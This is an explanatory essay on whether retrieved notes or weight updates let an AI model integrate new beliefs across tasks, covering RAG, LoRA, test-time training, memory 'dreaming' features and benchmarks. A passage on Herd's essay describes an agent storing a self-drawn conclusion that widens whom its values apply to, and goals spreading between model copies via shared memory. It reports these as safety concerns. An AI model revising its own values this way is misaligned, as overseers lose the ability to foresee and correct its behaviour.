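# Retrieved memory and weight updates as ways for an AI system to integrate its beliefs

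## What the two kinds of memory are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns most of what it knows during training, before anyone uses it. Developers who want an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to learn something after that have two main options. They can save records outside the model and show it the relevant ones when a question comes up (external memory), or they can change the numbers inside the model (a weight update). What a person tells an assistant once is often relevant many times later, and the choice of method affects how the assistant uses it then.

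For example, the owner of a small manufacturer in Hamburg might use an assistant for office work. While drafting an email, the owner mentions that the company's supplier of pump housings has moved its factory from Rotterdam to Izmir, in Turkey. The move affects delivery dates, since the parts now travel much further. Shipments now need a customs declaration, and the cargo insurance still covers the old route. Less obviously, the move affects next year's travel budget, because the company sends an engineer to inspect the factory twice a year. The owner will ask the assistant about each of these in separate sessions, weeks apart, and usually won't think to mention the move again.

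### Weights and context

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, the weights start out random. Training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Large models have billions of weights, and everyone who uses a given version of a model normally shares the same set.

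The context is the text that the model has before it when it produces an answer: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that the user or the software has added. It has a maximum length. From the context and the weights, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one):

p(next token | context, weights)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation.

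Only two things enter that formula, so a model with fixed weights carries nothing from one session to the next by itself. On Monday the context contains the news about Izmir, and the model can use it well until the session ends. On Thursday the owner opens a new session with a fresh context, and the weights are exactly what they were before Monday. An answer about the factory can then draw only on the original training. Praise or correction in a chat doesn't help, as Transformer points out, because it doesn't change the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that the text a model is currently processing does not automatically become long-term memory. For the model to use the news on Thursday, something has to put it into that session's context or into the weights.

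### How external memory works

The usual method is retrieval, and it has four steps.

1. **Write a record.** The software saves part of the conversation, or the model condenses it into a note such as "Pump housing supplier moved from Rotterdam to Izmir", ideally with a date and a source.
2. **Index it.** A separate, smaller model converts the note into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Many systems also index the words themselves.
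3. **Score it against the current query.** When the owner asks something new, the software converts the question into a vector q and compares it with the vector r of each record. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, q·r / (|q||r|), which approaches 1 as the directions align.
4. **Insert the top few.** The software copies the highest-scoring records, often between three and twenty, into the context along with the question. The model then answers as it would from any other text.

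Retrieved memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works only if the right record reaches the context and the model uses it. A note about pump housings should score well for "When will the pump housings arrive?" because they share a subject, but it will probably score poorly for "Draft next year's travel budget", which has almost nothing in common with it.

Each step can go wrong. At the writing stage, the system has to guess what will matter later, and Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) begins with this difficulty. At the scoring stage, a search by similarity of meaning can return something related instead of the exact item. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of deployed systems, recommends adding keyword search for things like file names and error codes, where a near match is useless. Even after the right item is inserted, the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues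 cite repeated findings that models use material in the middle of a long context less well.

This kind of retrieval is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The original version fetched passages from Wikipedia, a fixed library that someone else maintained. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes memory from both RAG and long contexts because a memory system must also decide what to store, when to revise it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. For example, if last year's note about Rotterdam is still in the store, a search for the factory's address may return both cities.

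Newer systems often let the model do the searching. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a company that builds memory systems, gives the example of a new engineer asking which setup instructions to follow. The agent (a model that takes actions in a series of steps) opens a note, finds that a newer document has replaced the old one, and opens the newer one for the details. It makes a series of decisions about what to read instead of relying on a single similarity score. A model drafting a travel budget can therefore decide to look up suppliers, but it has to start that search itself.

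### How a weight update works

A weight update starts with training text. To teach the model about the move, a developer might write the fact in many different wordings, or compose questions and answers about it. The training software then runs the model over this text and measures how badly it predicts each token. The standard measure, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens, weights)

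summed over the tokens. Suppose the text reads "The pump housings come from Izmir" and the model gives "Izmir" a probability of 0.01. That token adds about 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only about 0.1. Calculus then gives the gradient ∇L, which shows for every weight how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and the software moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

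new weights = old weights − η∇L

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After enough repetitions, the model produces "Izmir" even when its context contains no note.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The developer can keep the adapter in its own file and load it for some users and not for others.

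The loss rewards the model only for predicting the training text. Any effect on other subjects, such as customs or insurance, comes from the way the network happens to share its weights among them. This sharing can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the model had learned before.

A weight update also doesn't have to store facts. In its experiments, the company Engram kept a set of notes fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter, using reinforcement learning. The model attempted workplace questions, and training made higher-scoring sequences of actions more likely. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three collections of documents. A model trained only once still beat its untrained counterpart after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that the adapter had mostly learned how to use notes, while the facts stayed in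 the notes. Engram sells this kind of technology. Its tests scored answers to questions about a workspace, but didn't measure how many different tasks a single fact affected.

### Test-time training

Developers usually update a model's weights between uses, but in test-time training some of the weights change while the model reads. These "fast weights" form a small network inside the larger one. As each piece of input arrives, the model derives a key and a value from it, and an update step adjusts the fast weights so that the small network's output for the key is closer to the value. An apply step then passes a query through the adjusted network, and the output reflects earlier text that the model would otherwise have to look back over its context to use.

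Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, fitted this mechanism into ordinary pre-trained models. They added no new layers. Within selected layers, they let a single existing matrix change, the last one in the block that processes each token separately, and froze the rest. Their model reads in chunks, which worked best at 512 or 1,024 tokens. For each chunk it first applies the current matrix and only then updates it, by the rule

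new W = old W + η V̂ᵀZ

where Z holds the network's internal signals for the chunk and V̂ holds targets built from the tokens that follow. The matrix therefore accumulates associations of the form "after this came that". Earlier methods mostly trained the fast weights to reproduce the current token, and Feng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, their own target raises the score of the correct next token while the older target barely moves it.

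They gave a four-billion-parameter model further training with and without the mechanism and compared the two versions on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. Average accuracy was 78.7% with the mechanism and 74.3% without it at 64,000 tokens, and 77.0% and 74.8% at 128,000. The mechanism modestly improved how well the model used a single long text. When the document ends, the software resets the fast weights to their pre-trained state so that nothing carries over to the next document. An assistant built this way that absorbed the news about Izmir into its weights on Monday could have lost it by Thursday.

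### Location, lifetime and scope

Where a record is stored, how long it lasts, and which contexts use it are separate questions, as the reset in Feng and colleagues' design shows. People often conflate them by assuming that external records are temporary and selective while weights are permanent and universal. Zhang and colleagues make similar distinctions when they classify memory by where it is stored, how long it persists, how a system writes and reads it, and how far anyone can control it.

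| Form of memory | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Which contexts use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Context | Until the session ends | That session |
| Searchable notes | External store | Until someone deletes them | Those in which a search returns them |
| Summary added to every new chat | External store | Until the next revision | Every new chat |
| Fast weights with a reset | Weights | Until the document ends | That document |
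| Adapter for one customer | Weights, in a separate file | Until someone replaces it | Sessions that load it |
| Further training of the shared model | Weights | Until later training alters it | Every session of every user |

The third row describes an older version of Claude's memory, which a small number of organisations still have. The system rewrites a summary of past chats every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project (a separate workspace for related chats), according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In the newer version, a chat inside a project can draw on that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not on another project's memory. If the owner in Hamburg reports the move in a "Purchasing" project and plans travel in a "Finance" project, Claude will not have the news when planning the travel,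 however good the search is.

The last row needs a qualification. The model uses the changed weights in every calculation, but the fact they encode may not affect every answer it should. A model could name Izmir whenever someone asks for the factory's address and still plan deliveries from Rotterdam.

### Belief and belief integration

Whether a language model has beliefs in the full human sense is contested, but a behavioural definition lets us compare the two kinds of memory without settling that question. A model believes a claim to the extent that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, so an assistant that gives the right address but the wrong delivery date only partly believes in the move.

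Belief integration is the degree to which something learned in one context shapes answers and actions in every context where it is relevant. For the supplier, a test would cover the delivery schedule, customs forms, insurance and travel budget without mentioning the move, and measure how many of them reflect it. A fair test would also include cases where nothing should change, such as a different supplier that is still in Rotterdam, to catch an assistant that wrongly moves that supplier to Izmir too.

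Integration differs from recall, which requires only that the system can produce the fact when asked. It also differs from cross-context consistency, since an assistant that ignores the news and assumes Rotterdam in all four tasks is consistent but hasn't integrated the news. Coherence is another, stricter standard, which requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability and preferences to obey the axioms of expected utility.

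### What deployed assistants use in late 2026

Deployed assistants mainly use external memory. Engram describes text memory (notes, wikis and similar files) as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the documentation for the large products supports this claim. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, and that it looks for such material only when it is likely to improve a response. Claude saves short notes by topic during a conversation and can search earlier chats using RAG. AAIF's overview covers a wider range of tools, from instruction files for coding agents to databases that track how relationships change over time, and all the patterns it describes keep the information outside the weights.

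The main recent change is in how these systems maintain their records. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to, and the notes went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a background process that reads across many chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. After a trip, for example, it changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) uses the same word for a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and tidies its stored memories. This kind of dreaming edits text and does not train the model. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's work, the company's definition of agent memory explicitly excludes changes to the weights.

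The companies promise something close to belief integration. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic tells users that if they correct their firm's old name in one file, Claude will get it right in every later conversation. A name is an easy case because it is obvious where to use it. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, respects preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, and reports progress on all three. In one of its examples, a vegetarian asks for meal suggestions and gets suitable ones without repeating the preference. This goes beyond recall, though the connection between diet and meals is also obvious. The published examples do not trace one fact through a range of dissimilar tasks.

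Some AI companies do update a model's weights from use. Cursor, a maker of coding software, has described training its Composer model on real users' sessions and producing a new version every five hours. This training is meant to improve the model's coding, not to record facts such as where one customer's supplier has its factory. OpenAI may also use personal chats to improve future models if the user's settings permit it, but this is separate from the memory feature and doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. The owner in Hamburg also might not want the company's supplier arrangements in weights that millions of strangers share. Researchers are still working on more systematic ways to move new knowledge into the weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, still describes deployed models as "largely static", and Search Engine Journal's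 *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the proposed remedy, a scheduled offline training phase, as a design that Google has yet to ship.

### Four views

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether present practice can make a belief count wherever it matters, and their positions fall roughly into four groups.

- **Integration needs weight changes.** Only the weights take part in everything a model does, so a belief that stays in an external store will influence some contexts and miss others.
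- **Retrieval is enough.** A model that searches well and reasons well over a long context can work out the consequences of a record when it needs them, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, sets out a version of this case in which six months of work experience simply fits into the context.
- **Fragmentation is acceptable.** An agent can have different information available in different situations, as people do, and still act sensibly, so full integration is the wrong thing to demand.
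- **Both are needed, in sequence.** A system should record new information externally at first, where it is quick to add and easy to correct, and later train what proves durable into the weights.

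## The view that only weight changes integrate beliefs

People who hold this view usually start with a complaint about performance. After a year of working with a company, an assistant still answers questions with the weights it had on its first day, plus whatever notes the software supplies. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) state this complaint most carefully in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They think developers were right to ship external stores, because people can inspect, correct and delete the records, but they object to calling a store's growth "learning", since the model that reads it never changes.

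The defenders offer three further arguments that this matters for belief. They concern how widely the weights affect the system's behavior, what understanding is, and how training handles contradictions.

### Every context uses the same weights

1. A model uses its weights whenever it produces an answer, whatever its context contains.
2. A record in an external store affects an answer only if something places it in the context.
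3. In some contexts where a belief matters, nothing would prompt a search for the record.
4. Therefore a change to the weights can make the belief count in contexts that retrieval would miss.

Next year's travel budget at the Hamburg manufacturer is a context of this kind. Xu and colleagues compare a person who writes a lesson in a diary with a person who has absorbed it. The diary helps only if its owner consults it and the new situation is similar enough to the old one to bring the entry to mind. The person who has absorbed the lesson has it "available everywhere". According to *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Engram's founders similarly want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows a company the way an employee of several years does.

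Even if a fact in the weights can affect every answer it should, it may not do so, and concluding that it will requires another premise. For example, a model can learn "A is B" and still fail to produce "B is A".

A developer can also avoid the search by adding a summary to every new chat, as in Claude's older memory. Defenders of the view reply that the context has limited space. Xu and colleagues describe a simple case in which a task requires more facts than the system can supply at once, and the model can't work out the missing ones. They accept that a longer context, better compression or better selection would ease the problem. A summary can therefore bring a few important facts into every chat, but probably not everything a company has told its assistant over several years.

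### Reading notes without understanding them

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories but keep those from before the condition began. A model has the immediate present in its context and the distant past in the layers where training stored its knowledge. The end of training corresponds to the onset of the condition. Transformer likewise compares models to Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't remember them: "All he can do is check his notes."

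1. A reader can use a note only as far as the reader understands it.
2. What a model can understand depends on its weights.
3. Reading a note leaves the weights as they were.
4. Therefore notes give a model information without adding to what it can understand.

Behrouz and colleagues argue that test-time training doesn't solve this problem. They class it as a form of learning from context, because whatever the model gains disappears with the context. They propose a chain of layers that update at different rates, so that the slower ones can retain new information. Google researchers have since added an offline "sleep" phase, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

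Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, takes the argument furthest. Byrnes distinguishes knowledge from information and claims that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into an expert. Byrnes then imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed and putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books.

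This is because a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on each other within a pass. Concepts in linear algebra also build on each other, so a student can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. In Byrnes's view, one pass is too short to work through the whole sequence, and the next pass begins with the same weights and the same unintelligible textbook. A human student with the same books would take weeks or months, and her brain would change as she read.

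One reader replied that a model can write out explanations as it works. It can use those explanations in later passes, so it can reason through many more steps than a single pass allows, and a well-chosen explanation might replace a weight change. Byrnes answered that such text only makes the textbook longer. The reader granted that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought further training could teach them to write explanations they can use.

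Even if Byrnes is right, the argument doesn't cover the supplier's move. The model already has the concepts of a factory, a customs border and an insurance policy, so it would understand the note about Izmir if the note were in its context, but the note may never be placed there. The argument applies better to a new science, or to Byrnes's other example of a large body of interlocking knowledge about one firm's software, than to a single fact expressed in familiar terms.

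### Contradictions and the cost of storing them

1. Training fits one limited set of weights to a very large number of texts.
2. A pattern that helps to predict many texts makes better use of those weights than a separately memorised answer for each.
3. When texts contradict each other unpredictably, no setting of the weights can predict them all well.
4. An external store can hold contradictory notes at no cost.
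5. Therefore training pushes scattered experiences towards one consistent account, and storage doesn't.

Contradictions in the training documents raise the lowest average loss a model can reach. Suppose many documents contain the same passage about the pump housings, but half continue with "Izmir" and half with "Rotterdam". The model does best by giving each city a probability of 0.5, which leaves an average loss of about 0.69 at that token. If the documents agreed, the loss there could fall almost to zero.

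Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, connects this to the principle of minimum description length. On this principle, the best account M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

which is the length of the account plus the length of whatever the account leaves unexplained. One rule may generate all the correct answers to a set of problems. Random errors follow no rule, so the learner has to memorise each of them, and the description gets longer. Krestnikov uses the principle only as motivation, and warns that nobody should take it as a measured mechanism of training.

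Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about the savings that a shared rule can bring. Suppose that a field has k concepts and that the task is to combine any two of them, which makes N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. A retrieval system has stored the right answer for n of the pairs. For the rest, the model has to reason from the stored examples, and it reaches an accuracy of at most a. Overall accuracy is then at most

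n/N + (1 − n/N)a

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 0.6, the system needs at least 3,713 stored examples to reach an accuracy of 0.9. With 200 concepts it needs 14,925, about four times as many. For a learner that finds the underlying rule, the number of examples needed depends on how complex the rule is. If that complexity grows in proportion to the number of concepts, doubling the concepts only about doubles the number of examples needed.

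The theorem compares retrieval with a learner that finds the rule, and ordinary fine-tuning may not find it. The theorem also requires *a* to stay below the target. A model that can infer the rule from a few retrieved examples doesn't need to store thousands, and Xu and colleagues say that their result doesn't apply to such a model.

The part of the argument about contradictions has a more serious gap, because the loss has no term that compares the model's outputs about the factory's address with its outputs about delivery times. Agreement between the two has to come indirectly, from the fact that storing one consistent account takes less of the model's capacity than storing two.

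A model can sometimes store two conflicting accounts in little more space than one. If purchasing documents always name Izmir and finance documents always name Rotterdam, the model can predict the city from the type of document and have low loss on both. Its weights will then hold contradictory beliefs for different contexts. Systematic errors raise a similar problem. According to Krestnikov, a false rule that is as simple as the true one takes no more space to store, so compression does not lead the learner to drop it.

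The premise that nothing in an external store penalises contradictions is true of the store itself, but a background process that rewrites old notes, such as ChatGPT's, can find and remove some contradictions.

### Capability and coherence

These arguments come from people mainly interested in what a system can do. Xu and colleagues want agents that can handle new combinations of problems, Behrouz and colleagues want models that keep acquiring knowledge and skills, and Byrnes asks whether a model could master a new field.

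The researchers and commentators whose remarks Transformer reported in January 2026 also don't claim that weight changes would make a model's beliefs coherent. They disagree mostly about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that it might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that scaling up existing systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

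The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* comes closer to the subject of coherence in its discussion of "value systematization", which can happen when an agent reasons about its objectives and revises them. The essay presents this as a safety concern and doesn't say that it requires weight changes. It also predicts that goals will spread between copies of a model through shared memory banks as well as through online learning.

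Equally capable models can differ in coherence because a capability test scores each task separately, while coherence depends on how the answers fit together. A model that got every answer right would be consistent, since true answers can't contradict each other, but a model that makes mistakes may not be. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about where the factory is and 90% of the time about how long deliveries take. Its answers could conflict in 20% of cases if the two kinds of error never occur together, but might never conflict if they always do.

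Strict coherence requires still more. A model might give a probability of 0.9 that a factory is in Izmir and, in a separate session, 0.4 that the same factory is in Rotterdam. Its best guess is correct, but the two probabilities add up to more than 1. To infer coherence from capability, the defenders would need evidence that training that improves separate answers also makes them consistent with one another.

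### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that belief integration requires a lasting change to the weights. One good counterexample would refute it. Given the same experience and resources as a system that updates its weights, a system with fixed weights would have to learn new facts in one context and apply them just as reliably in every other relevant context, including those that give no hint of the facts. Xu and colleagues accept a similar condition for their own claim about performance. They write that if a fixed system consistently matches an updated one in some field, retrieval may be enough for that field.

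They also propose an experiment to test this. Agents would encounter concepts one at a time over many sessions and then answer questions that combine them. One version of the agent would retrieve past episodes, another would retrieve summarised rules, a third would train its experience into the weights, and a fourth would combine these methods. The testers would score each version once with its records available and once with the relevant ones withheld.

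A system that keeps what it learns in notes will do worse when someone takes the notes away, so a low score without records can't show that weight changes are necessary for a system that always has its notes. To assess belief integration, it is more useful to compare systems in normal working order on tasks that don't mention the fact. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark with a similar aim. Its criteria include whether a system updates outdated beliefs, combines new facts with what it already knew, and brings up a fact that is only implicitly relevant.

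The linear algebra experiment would test Byrnes's version of the strong claim, but nobody had run it when Byrnes described it. If the model made real progress from the textbooks alone, Byrnes would be wrong that understanding has to be in the weights.

The weak claim, that weight changes help, is much harder to refute, because if one update method fails, a better one might still work. Researchers would have to show that, across many methods and many kinds of fact, adding weight updates to a good retrieval system doesn't improve integration, or that the damage to other beliefs cancels the improvement.

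Several people who want models to learn through their weights defend only something like the weak claim. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether notes, retrieval and later training on them will together be enough, or whether something more fundamental has to change. Xu and colleagues recommend using both kinds of memory. They would train a lesson into the weights only when its lasting use justifies the cost and risk, and leave personal, temporary and fast-changing information in a store. By that standard, the news about the factory in Izmir would probably stay in a note.

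## The view that retrieved memory and reasoning are enough

People who hold this view think the supplier's move can stay in a note without handicapping the model. A model that reads the note can work out what follows for customs, insurance and travel, much as a new employee could from a good handover file. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the fullest case for this view. It assumes that researchers may never find a good way to train a deployed model on its own experience, partly because one day's work is too little data to fine-tune on. It concludes that a long context and good notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

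### Short memories and long documentation

In the essay's design, the model writes two kinds of text after each task. Memories are short notes that the software places in every later context, such as a note that a company prefers to communicate in German. Documentation is a long record of the work, which stays on disk until the model opens it. In the Hamburg example, a memory such as "Pump housings now come from Izmir, see the suppliers file" would already be in the context when the owner asked for a travel budget, so the request would not need to prompt a search.

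The obvious worry is space. The essay assumes a context of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

These figures are illustrative, and the essay describes them as close to a worst case. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer will have released a stronger model, which can use the existing notes and condense them. General intelligence would therefore come from the ordinary training of each new model, and local knowledge from the notes.

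The essay also suggests why people can't manage this way. A person can hold only about ten items in mind, so nearly everything else has to go into long-term memory. A model that can hold a million tokens may not need that step. One reader objected that current models can't learn to play chess as well as the best humans from material in their context. The author replied that a model could write down why it lost, and that a new session with those notes would play better. This dispute, like Byrnes's linear algebra example, is about skills more than single facts such as a factory's location.

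The author concedes that the method works only moderately well so far. To write a useful memory, a model has to judge what information a fresh session will lack and how the note will affect that session. Some models also bring up memories where they don't belong. The proposed remedy, which the author had not tested, is reinforcement learning. A model finishes a task and writes notes, a fresh copy attempts another task with them, and the reward depends on both results, minus a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the follow-up tasks would be similar to the first, 10% quite different and 1% identical. The different ones would teach the model when to ignore a note. As in Engram's experiments, the training would change the weights only to improve how the model handles notes, and the news about Izmir would stay in the text.

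Some evidence suggests that newer models take better notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave two models a folder for notes while they played the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files and won one badge. Fable 5 had written ten files, mostly strategies and rules that the screen didn't show, and had won four badges. But Fable 5 is a stronger model overall, so the badges don't show how much the notes contributed. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, warns against confusing the quality of a memory with the competence of the model using it.

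### How a stored belief can change what an agent pursues

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) is about safety, but its argument also applies to belief integration. An agent pursues its goals based on what it believes about the world, so a new belief can change its behavior even if its goals stay the same. Suppose developers train an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While reasoning about a task, it concludes that certain animals or AI systems are people too, and it saves that conclusion. When it retrieves the conclusion in later sessions, it will apply the same values to a much larger group.

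If Herd is right, a single stored sentence could affect a wide range of tasks without any change to the weights. Herd adds that an agent that reflects on its beliefs and values and remembers the results might become more coherent. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could turn out well or badly. Herd also lists fine-tuning as one of three kinds of memory that agents might use, and doesn't claim that notes are enough. The evidence so far consists of anecdotes about chatbots, and Herd recommends testing agents with memory in simple text-based worlds.

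A belief about who counts as a person also needs to be retrieved differently from a fact about a factory. Ai divides what an agent stores into facts, skills and "operators", such as "Never book overnight flights", which modify how the agent carries out many tasks. The system should retrieve an operator according to whom it concerns and when it applies, because a search by topic would miss many of the tasks it should affect. Correcting an operator should likewise change many later actions, while correcting a fact should change only those that depend on it.

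### What the "dreaming" features do

The notes a model writes during a task are often scattered, repetitive or wrong, and dreaming is meant to tidy them while the agent is idle. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic announced its version at a developer conference in May 2026. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of technical notes on the feature, each run takes one memory store and up to 100 session transcripts. Claude merges duplicate entries, replaces outdated or contradicted ones and adds lessons from the transcripts. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can compare the two before choosing which to use in future sessions.

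OpenAI's version also produces text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile with sections on work, hobbies and travel, and OpenAI lets users read and correct a summary of it. Users had looked for signs of fine-tuning in the 2025 version. In the discussion below Herd's essay, the writer Gwern noted that ChatGPT either recalled something from another chat or didn't. Fine-tuning would probably have produced vaguer, partial recall. Another commenter pointed out that tuning a separate model for each user would stop OpenAI from sending requests to whichever machine was free.

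Anthropic's clearest example of a corrected belief comes from the same Pokémon game. Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east, using a building near the western entrance as a landmark. Its notes wrongly placed the building on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it assumed it had already crossed. It fell from the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. During dreaming, as Qubit recounts, Claude checked the note against the session log and corrected it. It then went straight back into the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This was more than recall, because the correction changed a series of decisions. But those decisions all concerned the same cave system, and the note was obviously relevant to each one.

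A larger test involved about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents turned them into a wiki of 222 pages with 12,893 links, merging duplicates and checking claims against their sources. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* reports that answers met 61% of the grading criteria when the model had both the wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean analysis of the work, notes that the result rests on only 25 questions and reports no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually held the answer. That would make sense if the wiki helps mainly by connecting scattered facts.

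Dreaming can also promote a note to the text that every session loads. Anthropic advises caution because a mistaken note would then reach every session.

### Connecting facts when a question arrives

A dreaming process must make connections before it is clear which ones will matter. Another approach is to make them once there is a question. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model fixed and turns each document into a small network of people, things and events, linked by short question-and-answer pairs such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" and "Honolulu". The system creates these links only within each document. It connects different documents later, by following a chain from one answer to the next question.

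For example, someone asks when the mother of Lothair II, a medieval king, died. A language model first splits this into two questions: who was his mother, and when did she die? The search for the first returns Ermengarde of Tours, with a relevance score of 0.92, and Ermengarde of Hesbaye, with 0.78. The system puts each name into the second question and searches again, which gives scores of 0.94 and 0.93. It then ranks each chain by the geometric mean of its scores:

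√(0.92 × 0.94) ≈ 0.93  
√(0.78 × 0.93) ≈ 0.85

The system selects the first chain, which gives the date as 20 March 851. Because the system follows up to five chains at once, it can recover when the best match at the first step is wrong.

Rajesh and colleagues tested Panini on six sets of questions, four of which require combining several facts. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Panini averaged 56.1, compared with 53.3 for HippoRAG 2, the best competing system, and 29.9 for a model without retrieval. It gave the answering model about 320 tokens per question, less than half as many as ordinary passage retrieval. On two sets that included unanswerable questions, Panini declined to answer about 73% of the unanswerable ones, compared with about 59% for HippoRAG 2.

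Panini could combine two notes about the Hamburg company that nobody had linked. If one note records that an engineer inspects the pump housing factory twice a year, and another that the factory is now in Izmir, a chain can lead from the inspections to Turkey. But the benchmark questions include a starting point and specify which fact to find. "Draft next year's travel budget" includes no such starting point and doesn't specify a fact, so the planning step would have to generate the question about inspections. The benchmarks measure how well a system combines facts when asked for them, but not whether it retrieves an old fact that matters to a new task when nobody has asked for it.

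### Keeping several hypotheses

Most memory systems store one conclusion per subject, which can make a mistake hard to undo. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets no response from an online service several times and records that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each and shows them to the model together.

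Bayes' rule gives the ideal form of such an update. Suppose that after the owner's remark the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to Izmir and 0.1 to Rotterdam. Then a delivery note arrives with the Rotterdam address on it. The chance of seeing that address might be 0.8 if the factory is still in Rotterdam, and 0.2 if it has moved and the supplier is using up old forms. The new probability of Izmir is

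(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Izmir is still the better guess, but the assistant now has a reason to check. It next sees a Turkish export document, which had a 0.6 chance of appearing if the factory is in Izmir and a 0.02 chance if it isn't. The same calculation raises the probability of Izmir to about 0.985.

BeliefMem uses a simpler rule. When new evidence supports a conclusion with probability p, the system replaces p with

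1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. Here Δ is a language model's estimate of how strong the evidence is. Any conclusion that the evidence contradicts drops to 0.25. The delivery note would therefore cut Izmir from 0.9 to 0.25 at once, and Rotterdam would enter the store at 0.7 or more. If the export document had a strength of 0.8, Izmir would return to 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.85. Under this rule the conclusion with the latest support always comes out ahead, even if that support is weak. The numbers for competing conclusions also need not add up to 1, so they don't satisfy the probability axioms that coherence requires. Liao and colleagues themselves call them confidence scores.

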